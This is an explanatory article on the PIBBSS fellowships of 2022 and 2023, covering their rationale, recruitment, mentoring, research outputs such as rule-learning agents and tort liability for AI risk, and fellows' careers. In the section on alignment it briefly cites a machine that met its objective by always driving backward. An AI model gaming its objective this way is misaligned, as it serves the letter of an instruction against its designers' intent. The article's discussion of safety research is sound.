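# What PIBBSS organizers learned from their 2022 and 2023 summer research fellowships

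## What were the PIBBSS fellowships, and what were they meant to achieve?

The PIBBSS fellowships were three-month research programs held in the summers of 2022 and 2023. They paid researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy, physics and law to work on problems in AI safety, most of them with a mentor already working on those problems. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organization that ran the programs is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name and still runs. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) invited applications for a program in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

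AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In one small failure, described by Quanta Magazine in December 2022, a machine met its objectives by always driving backward. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and intention in far more capable systems. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann expressed alarm that AI systems keep getting more capable and people keep handing them more consequential decisions, while nobody has worked out how to make them reliably do what people want.

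Ammann and TJ, a researcher who goes by those initials, started PIBBSS. Ammann's *New Executive Team & Board* (2024) gives the founding year as 2021. Ammann's background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Nora Ammann*. TJ came from software engineering and, according to the institute's profile of TJ, was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, working on ethical and evolutionary aspects of AI progress.

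The organizers announced the fellowship on 18 December 2021. The first call for applications, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, set a deadline in January 2022 and covered a wide range of fields, including evolutionary biology, ecology, linguistics, sociology, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's future, funded the fellowship. The partners were two university-linked initiatives on existential risk, one Swiss and one at Stanford, and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague.

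### The central bet

Ammann's argument for the program starts from the difficulty of studying the AI systems that most worry alignment researchers. Scientists normally test hypotheses against the thing they are studying, and engineers try something, watch it fail and try again. Neither method works well here, because these systems do not exist yet and a first failure with a very powerful one might do serious harm. Anyone who wants to understand them in advance has to study a stand-in and assume that it resembles them in the ways that matter.

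In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann sorted alignment research by what it uses as a stand-in for future AI systems. Most technical safety work uses today's machine-learning systems. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI systems that run on today's methods, and much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, is closely related to it. Other researchers start with an idealized rational agent, much as economists and decision theorists do, and ask how any sufficiently powerful system would tend to act. This reasoning is common in agent foundations, theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimization are, which its practitioners hope will apply to any capable AI system.

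PIBBSS chose a different stand-in, intelligent systems that already exist. This assumes that intelligent behavior follows similar principles to some extent, regardless of its material or scale. If that is right, what scientists have learned about brains, evolving populations or markets should carry over to AI, at least in part.

Ammann deliberately uses the word "intelligent" loosely, to include systems that may not be intelligent in the way a person is. An economy, for example, allocates resources, which any individual would do badly, and a single cell develops into an organism by getting the right parts into the right places. Ammann claims that these systems all do complicated work, that researchers can study how they do it, and that the answers might overlap.

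Some of the proposed borrowing is direct. Neuroscientists have spent decades developing methods for working out what a densely connected network is doing, and interpretability researchers face much the same task. Economists have principal-agent theory, which describes what happens when one party acts for another whose interests differ, and alignment researchers can use it to state their own problem more exactly. Biology has examples of alignment holding and breaking down. The cells of a body mostly cooperate, but a few can turn cancerous and grow at the body's expense. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet it produced humans, who have goals of their own. Alignment researchers fear that training could likewise produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its trainers rewarded.

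Alignment researchers were already using analogies like these in 2021, but the organizers thought that using them properly takes more expertise than one person usually has. A researcher has to know both fields in detail, spot the concepts that match, check that the match holds, and find out where it breaks. Few alignment researchers have time to learn a second field that well. Most experts in the second field have never heard of alignment, and they have no career reason to take it up. PIBBSS would pay these experts and pair each of them with an alignment researcher.

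Ammann called this work "epistemic translation" and had described it in earlier notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. It takes more than swapping one vocabulary for another. A computer scientist may know that political philosophers have written extensively about justice and still be unable to use any of it, because nobody has put the central ideas into mathematical form. Ammann also argued in the notes that researchers in a young field who settle early on one way of framing the problem may lock everyone else into it, so trying several framings is more valuable there than in a mature science.

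A sample project in the fellowship's introductory post shows how indirect the link between nature and AI could be. Some ecologists think the tropics hold so many species because so much energy flows through tropical ecosystems. Energy-rich places such as rainforests also seem to contain many organisms with fairly simple ways of feeding, while energy-poor places have fewer species, several of them more versatile at finding food. Alignment researchers had been arguing over whether advanced AI would arrive as general-purpose agents or as an ecosystem of specialized services. Fellows would have studied whether the ecological pattern holds in deserts, alpine areas and oceans, whether existing models of energy flow help to explain it, and whether they could learn anything from those models about how economic incentives or available computing power favor specialized services over general agents.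 The question is interesting, but the pattern may not generalize, and computing power may not behave much like food.

Another sample project came from evolutionary biology, which has two explanations for why organisms tolerate mutations and shocks so well. One is that robust designs are so common among possible designs that even a random search tends to find them. The other is that evolution selects for robustness. Which explanation is right matters for AI because training is also a search through possible designs, and developers would like to know whether they can expect it to find robust systems unaided.

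### The organizers' own doubts

In the interview, Ammann advised being suspicious of every analogy and putting more trust in a conclusion that several different ones support. Human-centered concepts are particularly risky because human minds evolved to notice things at certain scales of space and time, and an AI system might do something important that those concepts would miss. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was even warier, because he had found that analogies for current AI systems confuse people more often than they help. But he granted that some leap of this kind is unavoidable when thinking about systems nobody has built yet.

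Looking for agreement among analogies is sensible, but agreement is strong evidence only when the analogies could have gone wrong independently. Brains are products of evolution, and markets consist of people with brains, so a feature that evolution, brains and markets share might be a principle of intelligence or a peculiarity of life on Earth.

The introductory post also included a pre-mortem, an exercise in which planners imagine that a project has failed and ask why. In it, the organizers considered that the analogies might turn out shallow, and so useless or confusing. The post cited, as an example of this complaint, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of forecasts that use biology to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The organizers relied on pairing visiting experts with alignment researchers to guard against this problem. The expert would notice when an analogy misdescribed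 the source field, and the alignment researcher would notice when it misdescribed AI.

A harder problem is that nobody can tell a deep analogy from a shallow one without a good deal of work. The organizers let alignment researchers propose the projects, and took a researcher's willingness to spend a summer mentoring one as a sign of its value. This filter is reasonable, but it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because if alignment lacks concepts that other fields have, alignment researchers are not obviously the best judges of which concepts those are. The organizers could reply, and came close to saying, that they needed only a few projects to succeed. Their only real answer to the worry that researchers from such distant fields would talk past each other was to run the program and find out.

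In their review of the 2022 program, the organizers wrote that they were skeptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to think that a given field would help with a given problem. They accepted that knowledge of machine learning matters for progress in alignment, but claimed that familiarity with many kinds of intelligent system was scarcer.

### What the organizers hoped to gain

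Before the first program began, Ammann and TJ set out four benefits they expected from it. First, fellows would share insights from their home fields with their mentors and, through published research, with alignment researchers in general. Second, some fellows would prove talented and motivated enough to do valuable work in alignment or AI governance. The organizers called their approach to this second benefit "hits-based", meaning they accepted that many attempts would achieve little as long as a few achieved a lot. Third, the program would connect alignment with other fields, making later exchanges easier. Fourth, it would help show whether this kind of research was worth supporting.

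Some of these benefits are easier to check than others. An outsider can read a paper or find out where a former fellow works, but a connection between two fields is much harder to observe. The program was also meant to produce information, and it would have produced some even if it had failed completely. Gaining information is a good reason to run a first experiment, but a weaker reason to repeat it.

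The emphasis also changed over time. In August 2022 Ammann, in the Alignment Forum's entry *PIBBSS*, described the aim as knowledge transfer from fields that study intelligent behavior in natural systems. By January 2023 the call for the second program, *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*, described research on parallels between natural and artificial systems. A year later, Ammann and Dusan Nesic, in *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023* (2024), called the fellowship "centrally a talent intervention". They knew of no other program that specifically offered people from these fields a way into technical AI safety research. The 2021 argument was still a reason to want such people, but a program that mainly produces researchers can succeed even if no insight from ecology or law ever changes how anyone aligns an AI system. Under the 2021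 argument, that result would have seemed disappointing.

### The two programs and their reviews

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mid-June to early September | Mid-June to mid-September |
| Organizers | Nora Ammann and TJ | Nora Ammann and Dusan Nesic |
| Fellows | 20 | 18 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 |
| Date of public review | 11 December 2022 | 16 February 2024 |

Most of the public evidence about how these programs went comes from two posts by the people who ran them. Both appeared on forums where AI safety researchers and their funders talk to each other, at times when the organizers had something at stake. Ammann and TJ had applied for money to run the program again when they published *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, and Ammann and Nesic were choosing fellows for 2024 when they published the 2023 review. The 2022 post is rather frank about what went wrong, but the organizers'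 judgment calls in both posts probably favor the program.

Ammann and TJ wrote the 2022 review mainly for people running similar initiatives. It has sections on successes and on failures and shortcomings, and an appendix on which kinds of project went well. It gives estimates of how many fellows made good progress and describes a few projects in a phrase each, but it doesn't include the individual research outputs, so readers can't inspect the work behind the estimates.

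One reader asked in the comments why the post had no links to the projects it praised. Ammann replied that much of the work had not come out yet. Some teams had posted updates, and others had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. Others were waiting for their ideas to mature or were concerned that publishing might spread hazardous information, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. The organizers had left publication decisions to fellows and mentors, but they offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation privately with anyone assessing the program. Someone who asked a similar question under the call for the 2023 program was told that the organizers would not share specifics without the fellows' permission. These reasons are fair, but they mean that the main evidence for the quality of the research is the organizers' own opinion.

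The 2023 review is almost the reverse, with much more that an outsider can check but little self-criticism. Ammann and Nesic wrote it for people assessing the fellowship's impact as well as for people planning their own programs. They listed all 18 fellows and described each one's work, and noted that one fellow had submitted nothing in writing. In the introduction they promise a part on "what we learned from running it", but the text goes straight from the views of fellows, mentors and organizers to the list of projects, without any such section. They do give a few lessons earlier, when explaining what they changed after 2022, but nearly all of these concern changes that worked.

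A fuller account may be in the internal report that Ammann and Nesic wrote in September 2023 and drew on for the public post, but they did not publish it. Readers instead have anonymous testimonials, nearly all warm, that the organizers picked from their final surveys. The organizers gave no figures for how many fellows or mentors responded, or for how the less enthusiastic ones answered. For 2022, they had reported how many mentors filled in the survey and how those mentors rated the use of their time.

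## How were fellows recruited, taught and mentored?

Before the first program, the organizers did not know whether strong researchers from the natural and social sciences would apply to work on AI risk, but enough did. PIBBSS received 121 applications for 2022, gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. The organizers did not publish how many offers they made, so some of the roughly 20 interviewees who did not become fellows may have turned down an offer.

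### Who came

The organizers gave an approximate count of the fellows' backgrounds:

| Field | Fellows in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Philosophy, including philosophy of science | 5 |
| Complex systems, network theory and physics | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

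Thirteen of the 20 fellows came from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences. Judging by the whole applicant pool, the organizers thought they had done particularly well in those fields, and passably in biology and computational social science. They did badly in the theoretical social sciences, meaning legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and parts of sociology. Two economists joined, but Ammann and TJ listed the gap among the program's failures and called it a missed opportunity.

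The gap is awkward for a program with "social systems" in its name, especially as PIBBSS had asked for political economists and legal theorists in its first call for applications. Ammann and TJ did not explain it in their review. One possible reason is that alignment researchers already borrow heavily from decision theory, information theory and cognitive science, so a philosopher or physicist reading the call could see where they might fit more easily than a legal theorist could.

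Most fellows in the second program again studied natural systems, though one assistant professor of law joined. PIBBSS had held two information sessions, one at a convenient time for people in Asia, and written descriptions of the fellowship in three lengths for supporters to share (PIBBSS, 2023). Ammann and Nesic still believed that social systems had lessons to offer. They attributed the imbalance to having gained more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory, which restates the imbalance without explaining it.

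Most of the 2022 fellows were also new to AI safety. Of the 20, six had almost no exposure to AI risk, ten had heard of it but had not encountered the technical discussions, and four had encountered those discussions. This suited the program's purpose, since people already working on alignment would have had less to gain, but it meant the organizers had a lot to teach.

Fellows with little research experience had a harder summer than the others, and the organizers concluded that they had needed more structure. This is unsurprising, because fellows had only 12 weeks to get to know an unfamiliar field, settle on a question with a busy mentor, and make progress on it. People who have been through most of a PhD have usually practiced narrowing a question and abandoning one that isn't working. They also know more about their home field, and the argument for the program depends on fellows having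 that knowledge.

Ammann and TJ decided to be less willing to take applicants without graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, but allowed exceptions. In 2023 the fellows' average research experience rose by about three years. The typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc, which suggests that the whole group had become more experienced, and not just that a few senior people had raised the average of the 18 fellows. PIBBSS has kept this policy. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* is aimed at PhD and postdoctoral researchers, but anyone with comparable experience may apply, whatever their credentials.

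### The dispute over selection

Outsiders can't easily judge whether PIBBSS picks the right people. In 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS, another program that trains AI safety researchers, explained a grant made to PIBBSS and was not entirely confident that its selection process was as good as it could be. Kidd had not examined the process. MATS had found it hard to choose applicants and mentors, and Kidd thought that choosing a portfolio of speculative research would be difficult too. Kidd suggested that PIBBSS publish how it selected applicants and set research priorities, and ask for feedback.

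Nesic replied that people who know PIBBSS well, including board members, alumni and mentors, first read the applicants' CVs and letters of motivation. Those who pass do work trials, which involve writing a research proposal and pulling together existing research. Interviews and matching with mentors come next, followed by the final decision, which mentors make, according to a colleague in the same discussion. PIBBSS had raised its bar as the fellowship became better known, so the number of applicants passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years. Nesic thought the system worked at that size but would have to become more robust if the fellowship grew.

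This answers part of Kidd's question. A steady number of people at the second stage shows that the reviewers can handle the workload, but not that they choose well. To check their choices, PIBBSS would need to compare its ratings of applicants with what those people later did, ideally including some whom it narrowly rejected. Nesic also didn't describe the criteria, so it is unclear how a panel drawn largely from PIBBSS's own network decides whether an ecologist's proposal is good ecology.

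Clem, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that publishing these processes was "actually really important" and admitted that PIBBSS did not do it very well. But Clem wanted the feedback to also come from people outside AI safety, and hoped for a way of setting priorities that was more compatible with academic norms. That seems right for a program that recruits from academic disciplines. The 2026 call describes the application stages but gives little idea of how PIBBSS ranks applicants. They submit a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional work samples, then go through interview rounds in which they develop a proposal and find a mentor.

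### Teaching and mentoring in 2022

Before the summer, incoming fellows spent six weeks in a reading group that introduced the main ideas about AI risk. The organizers then opened the fellowship with a retreat outside Oxford. Some sessions covered reasons to worry about advanced AI, such as instrumental convergence. This is the argument that systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources and staying switched on. Others were introductory lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. There were also sessions on how to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet and how to recognize where an analogy stops working.

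The organizers held a second retreat near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended, where fellows presented their research and asked for feedback. Fellows also practiced "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement they tried it on was whether representations play a qualitatively different role in human cognition than in the cognition of cells.

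Between retreats the program was fairly loose. Speakers from alignment and other fields gave talks roughly every two weeks. Alex Turner spoke about shard theory, an account of how values form in a system as it learns, and Michael Levin spoke about layers of agency in living things. There were also weekly check-ins and optional co-working sessions. The organizers helped fellows with their research, though they helped some more than others. Each fellow received $3,000 a month, plus support for travel and accommodation, for example to visit a mentor. Using the shared office in Prague was optional, so most of the work was remote. The organizers thought they had introduced newcomers to AI risk better than expected, but they were less happy with how they had taught machine learning.

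Mentors are scarce in AI safety, and mentoring a fellow over the summer takes time away from their own research. The organizers therefore asked them how the fellowship compared with what they would otherwise have been doing. Ten of the 14 mentors answered. Six considered the fellowship a better use of their time, two considered it equally good, and the other two presumably considered it worse.

The four missing answers could change the picture somewhat:

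| View of the fellowship as a use of time | Among the 10 who answered | If none of the other 4 agreed | If all of the other 4 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good or better | 8 (80%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Strictly better | 6 (60%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

So even on the least favorable assumption, most mentors lost nothing by taking part, though it is less certain that most of them gained. One mentor, Peter Eckersley, died close to the end of the program, which probably accounts for one of the missing answers. The ratings may be a little generous, because the mentors had chosen to take part and were giving their opinion to the people who had invited them.

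Mentors said that the fellow's perspective had helped them develop their thinking on a research direction, and that they had met current or possible collaborators. They also mentioned concrete progress on the projects, though other people would not see much of what mentors gained.

### Too little in writing

The organizers were fairly happy with the research in 2022 but thought too little of it was, by the end of the summer, in a form other people could read. They considered this one of the main things to improve, perhaps the main one.

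The organizers thought fellows answered to two sets of incentives. Most had an academic or professional career to return to, which could reduce the time they gave the fellowship and influence their choice of topic and what they tried to produce. Ammann and TJ suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for something like a paper when a forum post would have been quicker. An idea held back for a paper may take many months to reach other alignment researchers, who meanwhile can't criticize it or build on it.

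This is plausible, but the organizers presented it as a suspicion and gave no supporting figures. Twelve weeks is a short time to produce a paper in a new field, so even fellows without career pressures might have finished little. Some teams also had other reasons to wait, as Ammann had explained in the comments, and teams on similar topics made different choices. Two teams were studying goal-directed behavior as a dynamical system (one described by how its state changes over time), and by the time of the review one of those teams had posted two updates on the Alignment Forum.

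The preference for forum posts also has a drawback. A post can bring comments from alignment researchers within days, but few neuroscientists will see it, and it will probably count for little when a neuroscientist applies for a job in their own field. A paper in a neuroscience journal takes longer but may bring more neuroscientists into the conversation, which was another of the program's aims. The organizers' solution was to ask for intermediate output, which needn't stop anyone from writing a paper later.

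The organizers also planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. This could make it harder to recruit the more experienced fellows they wanted, because late-stage PhD students and postdocs are often under the most pressure to publish in their own fields.

### What changed in 2023

In the second program, fellows worked remotely for the first half, then were required to spend six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided accommodation and a shared office. PIBBSS kept the reading groups, speakers and two retreats from the first program. Ammann and Nesic believed that having everyone in one place contributed significantly to the research and to the fellows' understanding of AI risk and motivation to work on it.

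The organizers' most direct remedy for the shortage of writing was to require a project report from each fellow at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, the progress so far, and how the work was supposed to help with AI safety. Fellows also had to include a pre-mortem. Explaining in June how a project might fail gives a fellow a chance to change it before September, and lets the organizers see early who is stuck.

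PIBBSS (2023) also scheduled an online symposium where fellows could present their work over four evenings, from 19 to 22 September. Each speaker had half an hour, followed by further discussion in a separate room. The published program listed 15 of the 18 fellows, two of them without a title yet. About 170 people attended at some point. The organizers planned to record most of the talks, so fellows who had not finished a paper could still have something public to show. Presenting to strangers on a fixed date also gave fellows a good reason to get their results in order.

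Because mentors were scarce, the organizers considered running part of the fellowship with less mentoring after the 2022 program, and making up for it with help from staff, discussion among fellows and pairings with junior AI researchers. In 2023 they let a handful of fellows pursue their own projects without a mentor. There were 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors had one fellow and some had two, so between two and five fellows had no mentor.

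Ammann and Nesic set a fairly high bar for this arrangement. They had to be excited about the proposed research and have enough evidence that the applicant could work independently. Afterward, they judged that the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage. But the fellows who qualified were the ones least likely to need a mentor, so their success is weak evidence that others could manage without one. These fellows may also have been the ones who would have taken up the least of a mentor's time. The 2026 call offers every fellow a dedicated mentor.

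Organizing all this took about 1.5 full-time posts, split between two people, or one full-time organizer for every 12 fellows. PIBBSS had earlier advertised for a full-time project manager to lead a team of one to three others, so its staff was small compared with its plans. Outside collaborators helped assess applications and run the reading groups, and developed software for managing applications. The staffing figure excludes their work and the mentors' time, and the organizers did not say how many months it covers, so it can't be used to calculate the program's total cost.

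### Which remedy worked?

Ammann and Nesic were considerably more excited about the 2023 research than the 2022 research. They thought the project reports and their own greater attention to output had helped. They may well be right, but the 2023 fellows were also about three years more experienced on average and worked side by side for six weeks. All these changes came in the same summer, and any of them could have produced more and better writing.

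The testimonials point to different causes, so they don't settle the matter. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague and found the office very good for productivity, which suggests the residency helped. One mentor gave very little guidance but received pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week, which sounds more like the result of choosing an able and independent fellow.

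Requiring every fellow to write three reports is also bound to produce more written material, even if the research is no better. In 2023, 17 of the 18 fellows submitted written work, but the organizers published no such count for 2022, so the size of the increase is unknown.

The organizers could have required reports from only half of the fellows and compared the two groups, but with nine people in each, only a very large difference would have stood out from the ordinary variation between projects. The 2024 program didn't separate the causes either, because PIBBSS kept the reports and the symposium while lengthening the residency to three months and again recruiting more senior fellows.

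This matters most to someone who wants to run a similar program with less money. Housing 18 people in Prague for six weeks is expensive, whereas project reports require little besides the time to write and read them. A remote program could get much of the benefit if most of it came from the reports, but not if most of it came from the residency.

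## What research and career changes followed?

Ammann and TJ sorted the 2022 projects by the part of AI safety each was meant to help. Their approximate counts add up to all 20 fellows and 18 projects, since a few fellows worked together.

| Research area | Fellows | Projects | What fellows worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | What agency, optimization and cognition are |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | Adaptive behavior in systems of many types and sizes |
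| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and the moral status of digital ones |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Interpretability, value learning, deception by machines |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Machine-learning experiments and engineering |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | How AI affects knowledge and society |

The organizers thought that agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds had most consistently made valuable progress. Roughly half of the nine projects in these areas gained what the organizers called research momentum.

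The organizers attribute this to shared vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory already asks what it means for an agent to choose well, and a physicist who studies complex systems already asks how order arises from many interacting parts. Alignment researchers ask much the same questions in similar terms, so the fellowship only had to guide fellows toward the versions that matter for AI. The drawback is that this research mostly helps indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI systems will behave or by informing later work on interpretability and on specifying what a system should do.

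### Why prosaic projects were harder

Research on today's machine-learning methods can be put to practical use more directly, but the organizers found it much harder to bring in ideas from other fields. Their example was applying evolutionary theory to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A biologist first has to decide what corresponds to an organism, a gene or a population. Ordinary training adjusts one network in small steps, without breeding many networks and keeping those with the most descendants, so a result about natural selection may not apply until someone works out a correspondence in detail. Ammann and TJ thought that researchers understood these correspondences too poorly, and that fellows had to build new concepts before they could use what they knew.

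Mentors were less excited about the foundational prosaic projects afterward than about the rest of the portfolio. Some of the five projects gained momentum, and success correlated strongly with how much machine learning the fellow already knew. That correlation is plausible, but five projects is a very small sample. The organizers also gave no success rate for this group. If two of the five succeeded, that would differ too little from four or five out of nine to mean much. The mentors' opinions and the organizers' account of the difficulty are better evidence for the finding than the counts.

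The organizers planned to teach more about machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, give prosaic projects more help, and favor applicants for those projects who had already worked with machine learning. This preference would probably make more of these projects succeed, but it narrows the pool to people who have already partly crossed the gap the fellowship was meant to bridge.

Some 2023 fellows ran into the same difficulty. One wrote in the final survey that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. Guillaume Corlouer's project, which Ammann and Nesic summarized in their 2023 review, shows that even a mathematical theory of learning needs a lot of checking. Singular learning theory explains how singularities, certain irregular points in a model's space of possible settings, affect what an idealized Bayesian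 learner learns. Corlouer instead simulated stochastic gradient descent, the method developers actually use to train networks, on very simple models with one or two dimensions. The theory's predictions held when training moved from a regular region into a singular one, but seemed to fail when training got stuck in a singular region.

### What became of the research

Ammann and TJ judged that "at least 6–10" of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research programs. This estimate is hard to interpret because it gives a range as a minimum, and the review didn't link to the work. The organizers told the reader who complained about the missing links that leaving them out was fairly justifiable for promising projects that had become long-term collaborations. They counted three to five of these.

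At least one project supports that reply. In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (2024), Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues thanked the fellowship as the place where they conceived the project and ran the first simulations. None of them was a 2023 fellow, so the work almost certainly began in 2022 and took about two years to be published.

Reinforcement learning describes animal behavior well in short experiments but less well over a whole life, when rewards can be too rare to learn much from. Researchers often add intrinsic motivation by hand, for example as a bonus for trying something new. Sandbrink and colleagues had a neural network learn it instead. One component of their simulated agent learned from rewards, starting from scratch in each life. Another learned across 500,000 simulated lives, somewhat as evolution does, but within a life it normally received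 only the agent's past actions, not the resulting rewards. The two components had equal weight in choosing each action.

Each life consisted of 100 choices among ten options with different payoffs. The agent earned 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for a standard formula that favors rarely tried options and 59.9 for an agent that explored at random half the time. But the statistics reported for this comparison are inconsistent. The team gave a standard error of 25.9 for its own agent, which means leads of 15 and 28 could easily be due to chance, but its test results would make chance a very unlikely explanation for either lead. The same figures appear in the team's shorter workshop paper, *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (2024).

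The result was clearer in a variation where the same option was best in every life. The agent chose it from the first step, much as an animal acts on instinct, and earned 999.9 against the formula's 908.2. When payoffs could change during a life, the agent beat both the formula and random exploration if the chance of change at each step was 10%. The formula did slightly better than the agent at 20%, and random exploration beat the agent 17 to 12 at 50%.

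This is a reasonable contribution to cognitive science, and the team connected it to safe exploration. But they mostly applied ideas from machine learning to the study of animals, while the organizers had set out to do the opposite.

A 2023 project went in the intended direction, applying theories of human cooperation to AI. Ninell Oldenburg of the University of Copenhagen worked with Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT on how an AI agent could learn a community's unwritten rules by watching. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses the idea from those theories that a newcomer assumes everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. A newcomer who sees somebody walk past free food can then infer that there may be a rule against taking it.

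The agent starts with a low probability for each of 68 possible rules and revises these as it watches the others act:

P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

A rule becomes more believable to the agent when people act as they would if the rule were in force. The agent predicts how they would act by planning as if it were in their place. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers each rule as though no other rule existed.

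Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river, where apples grew back more slowly if the agents picked too many or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules. For example, they had to stay away from apples on other agents' land, and those in the cleaner's role had to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error needed millions. When the rules were in force, the agents also collected more apples in total and fewer fields dried out.

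However, the newcomer learned too many rules. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or about four real rules and nine false ones. In some runs it decided that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the others kept the river clean and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also unsure whether farmers had to pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

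In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but the population could forget its obligations even when they lived 600. When three agents started with no established rules, they still converged on a shared set, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built all of these agents to be motivated to obey whatever rules they believed in. They acknowledged this and left punishment for later work. They therefore tested whether an agent can learn the rules, but assumed the part of alignment that concerns wanting to follow them. They presented the work at a leading conference on multi-agent systems in May 2024 and released the code.

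In another 2023 project, this one in agent foundations, Martín Soto studied updateless decision theories, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Paying after the coin lands tails just loses $100, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The logical version of the problem replaces the coin with a mathematical fact the agent can work out, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. It is much harder to say what the agent should have planned "before" knowing such a fact, because the fact could never have been otherwise.

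Soto looked for an algorithm with several desirable properties and tried to establish which of them conflict. The algorithm Soto found had many of the properties but lacked some important ones, and Soto drew general conclusions about updateless theories from this failure. Ammann and Nesic listed the "significant results" among the year's highlights. Their summary doesn't identify the properties or say which ones conflict. Another researcher would most want to know both, because the project's main product is an account of which properties can be combined.

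The project with the most visible later results came from law, a field in which PIBBSS had found it hard to recruit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had worked mainly on climate policy, spent the 2023 fellowship on tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over harms other than broken contracts. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that AI companies impose risks on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. If companies had to pay for the harm, they would have a reason to take more care, and regulators would not need to know in advance which precautions work.

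*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil's summary for AI safety researchers, describes two obstacles in American law. First, victims generally have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count as one. Weil proposed strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities, and under which a company pays even if it was careful. The second, harder obstacle is that nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before fully compensating the victims' families.

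Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagined a system that had done limited harm but carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the disaster and 8,000 from extinction, counting only the eight billion people alive now. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, that comes to $81 billion. A court would add punitive damages based on this risk to the ordinary compensation, with larger punitive damages where preventing the actual accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

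These awards might themselves be too large to collect. Weil assumed an insurance limit of $1 trillion in the paper, but understood that policies currently cover at most about $10 billion and thought the real limit needed investigating. The proposal would also require a major change in the law, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness and courts have never based them on harms that didn't happen. Weil thought legislatures were more likely than courts to make that change.

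Weil conceded a more basic limit in a reply to a reader. The scheme works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe, or if the people running AI companies expect that they won't. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

Weil kept working on the proposal. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued against three scholars who wanted liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil was regularly consulting with legislators and other policymakers on AI by February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil on the proposal.

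Because the proposal concerns companies, which tort law already governs, Weil didn't have to find an analogy between law and neural networks. This fits the organizers' 2022 finding that expertise transfers best when it needs little translation.

### Careers

Ammann and TJ believed that at least 11 to 15 of the 2022 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also claimed that the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, compared with what would have happened without it, because many of them had known little or nothing about the subject beforehand.

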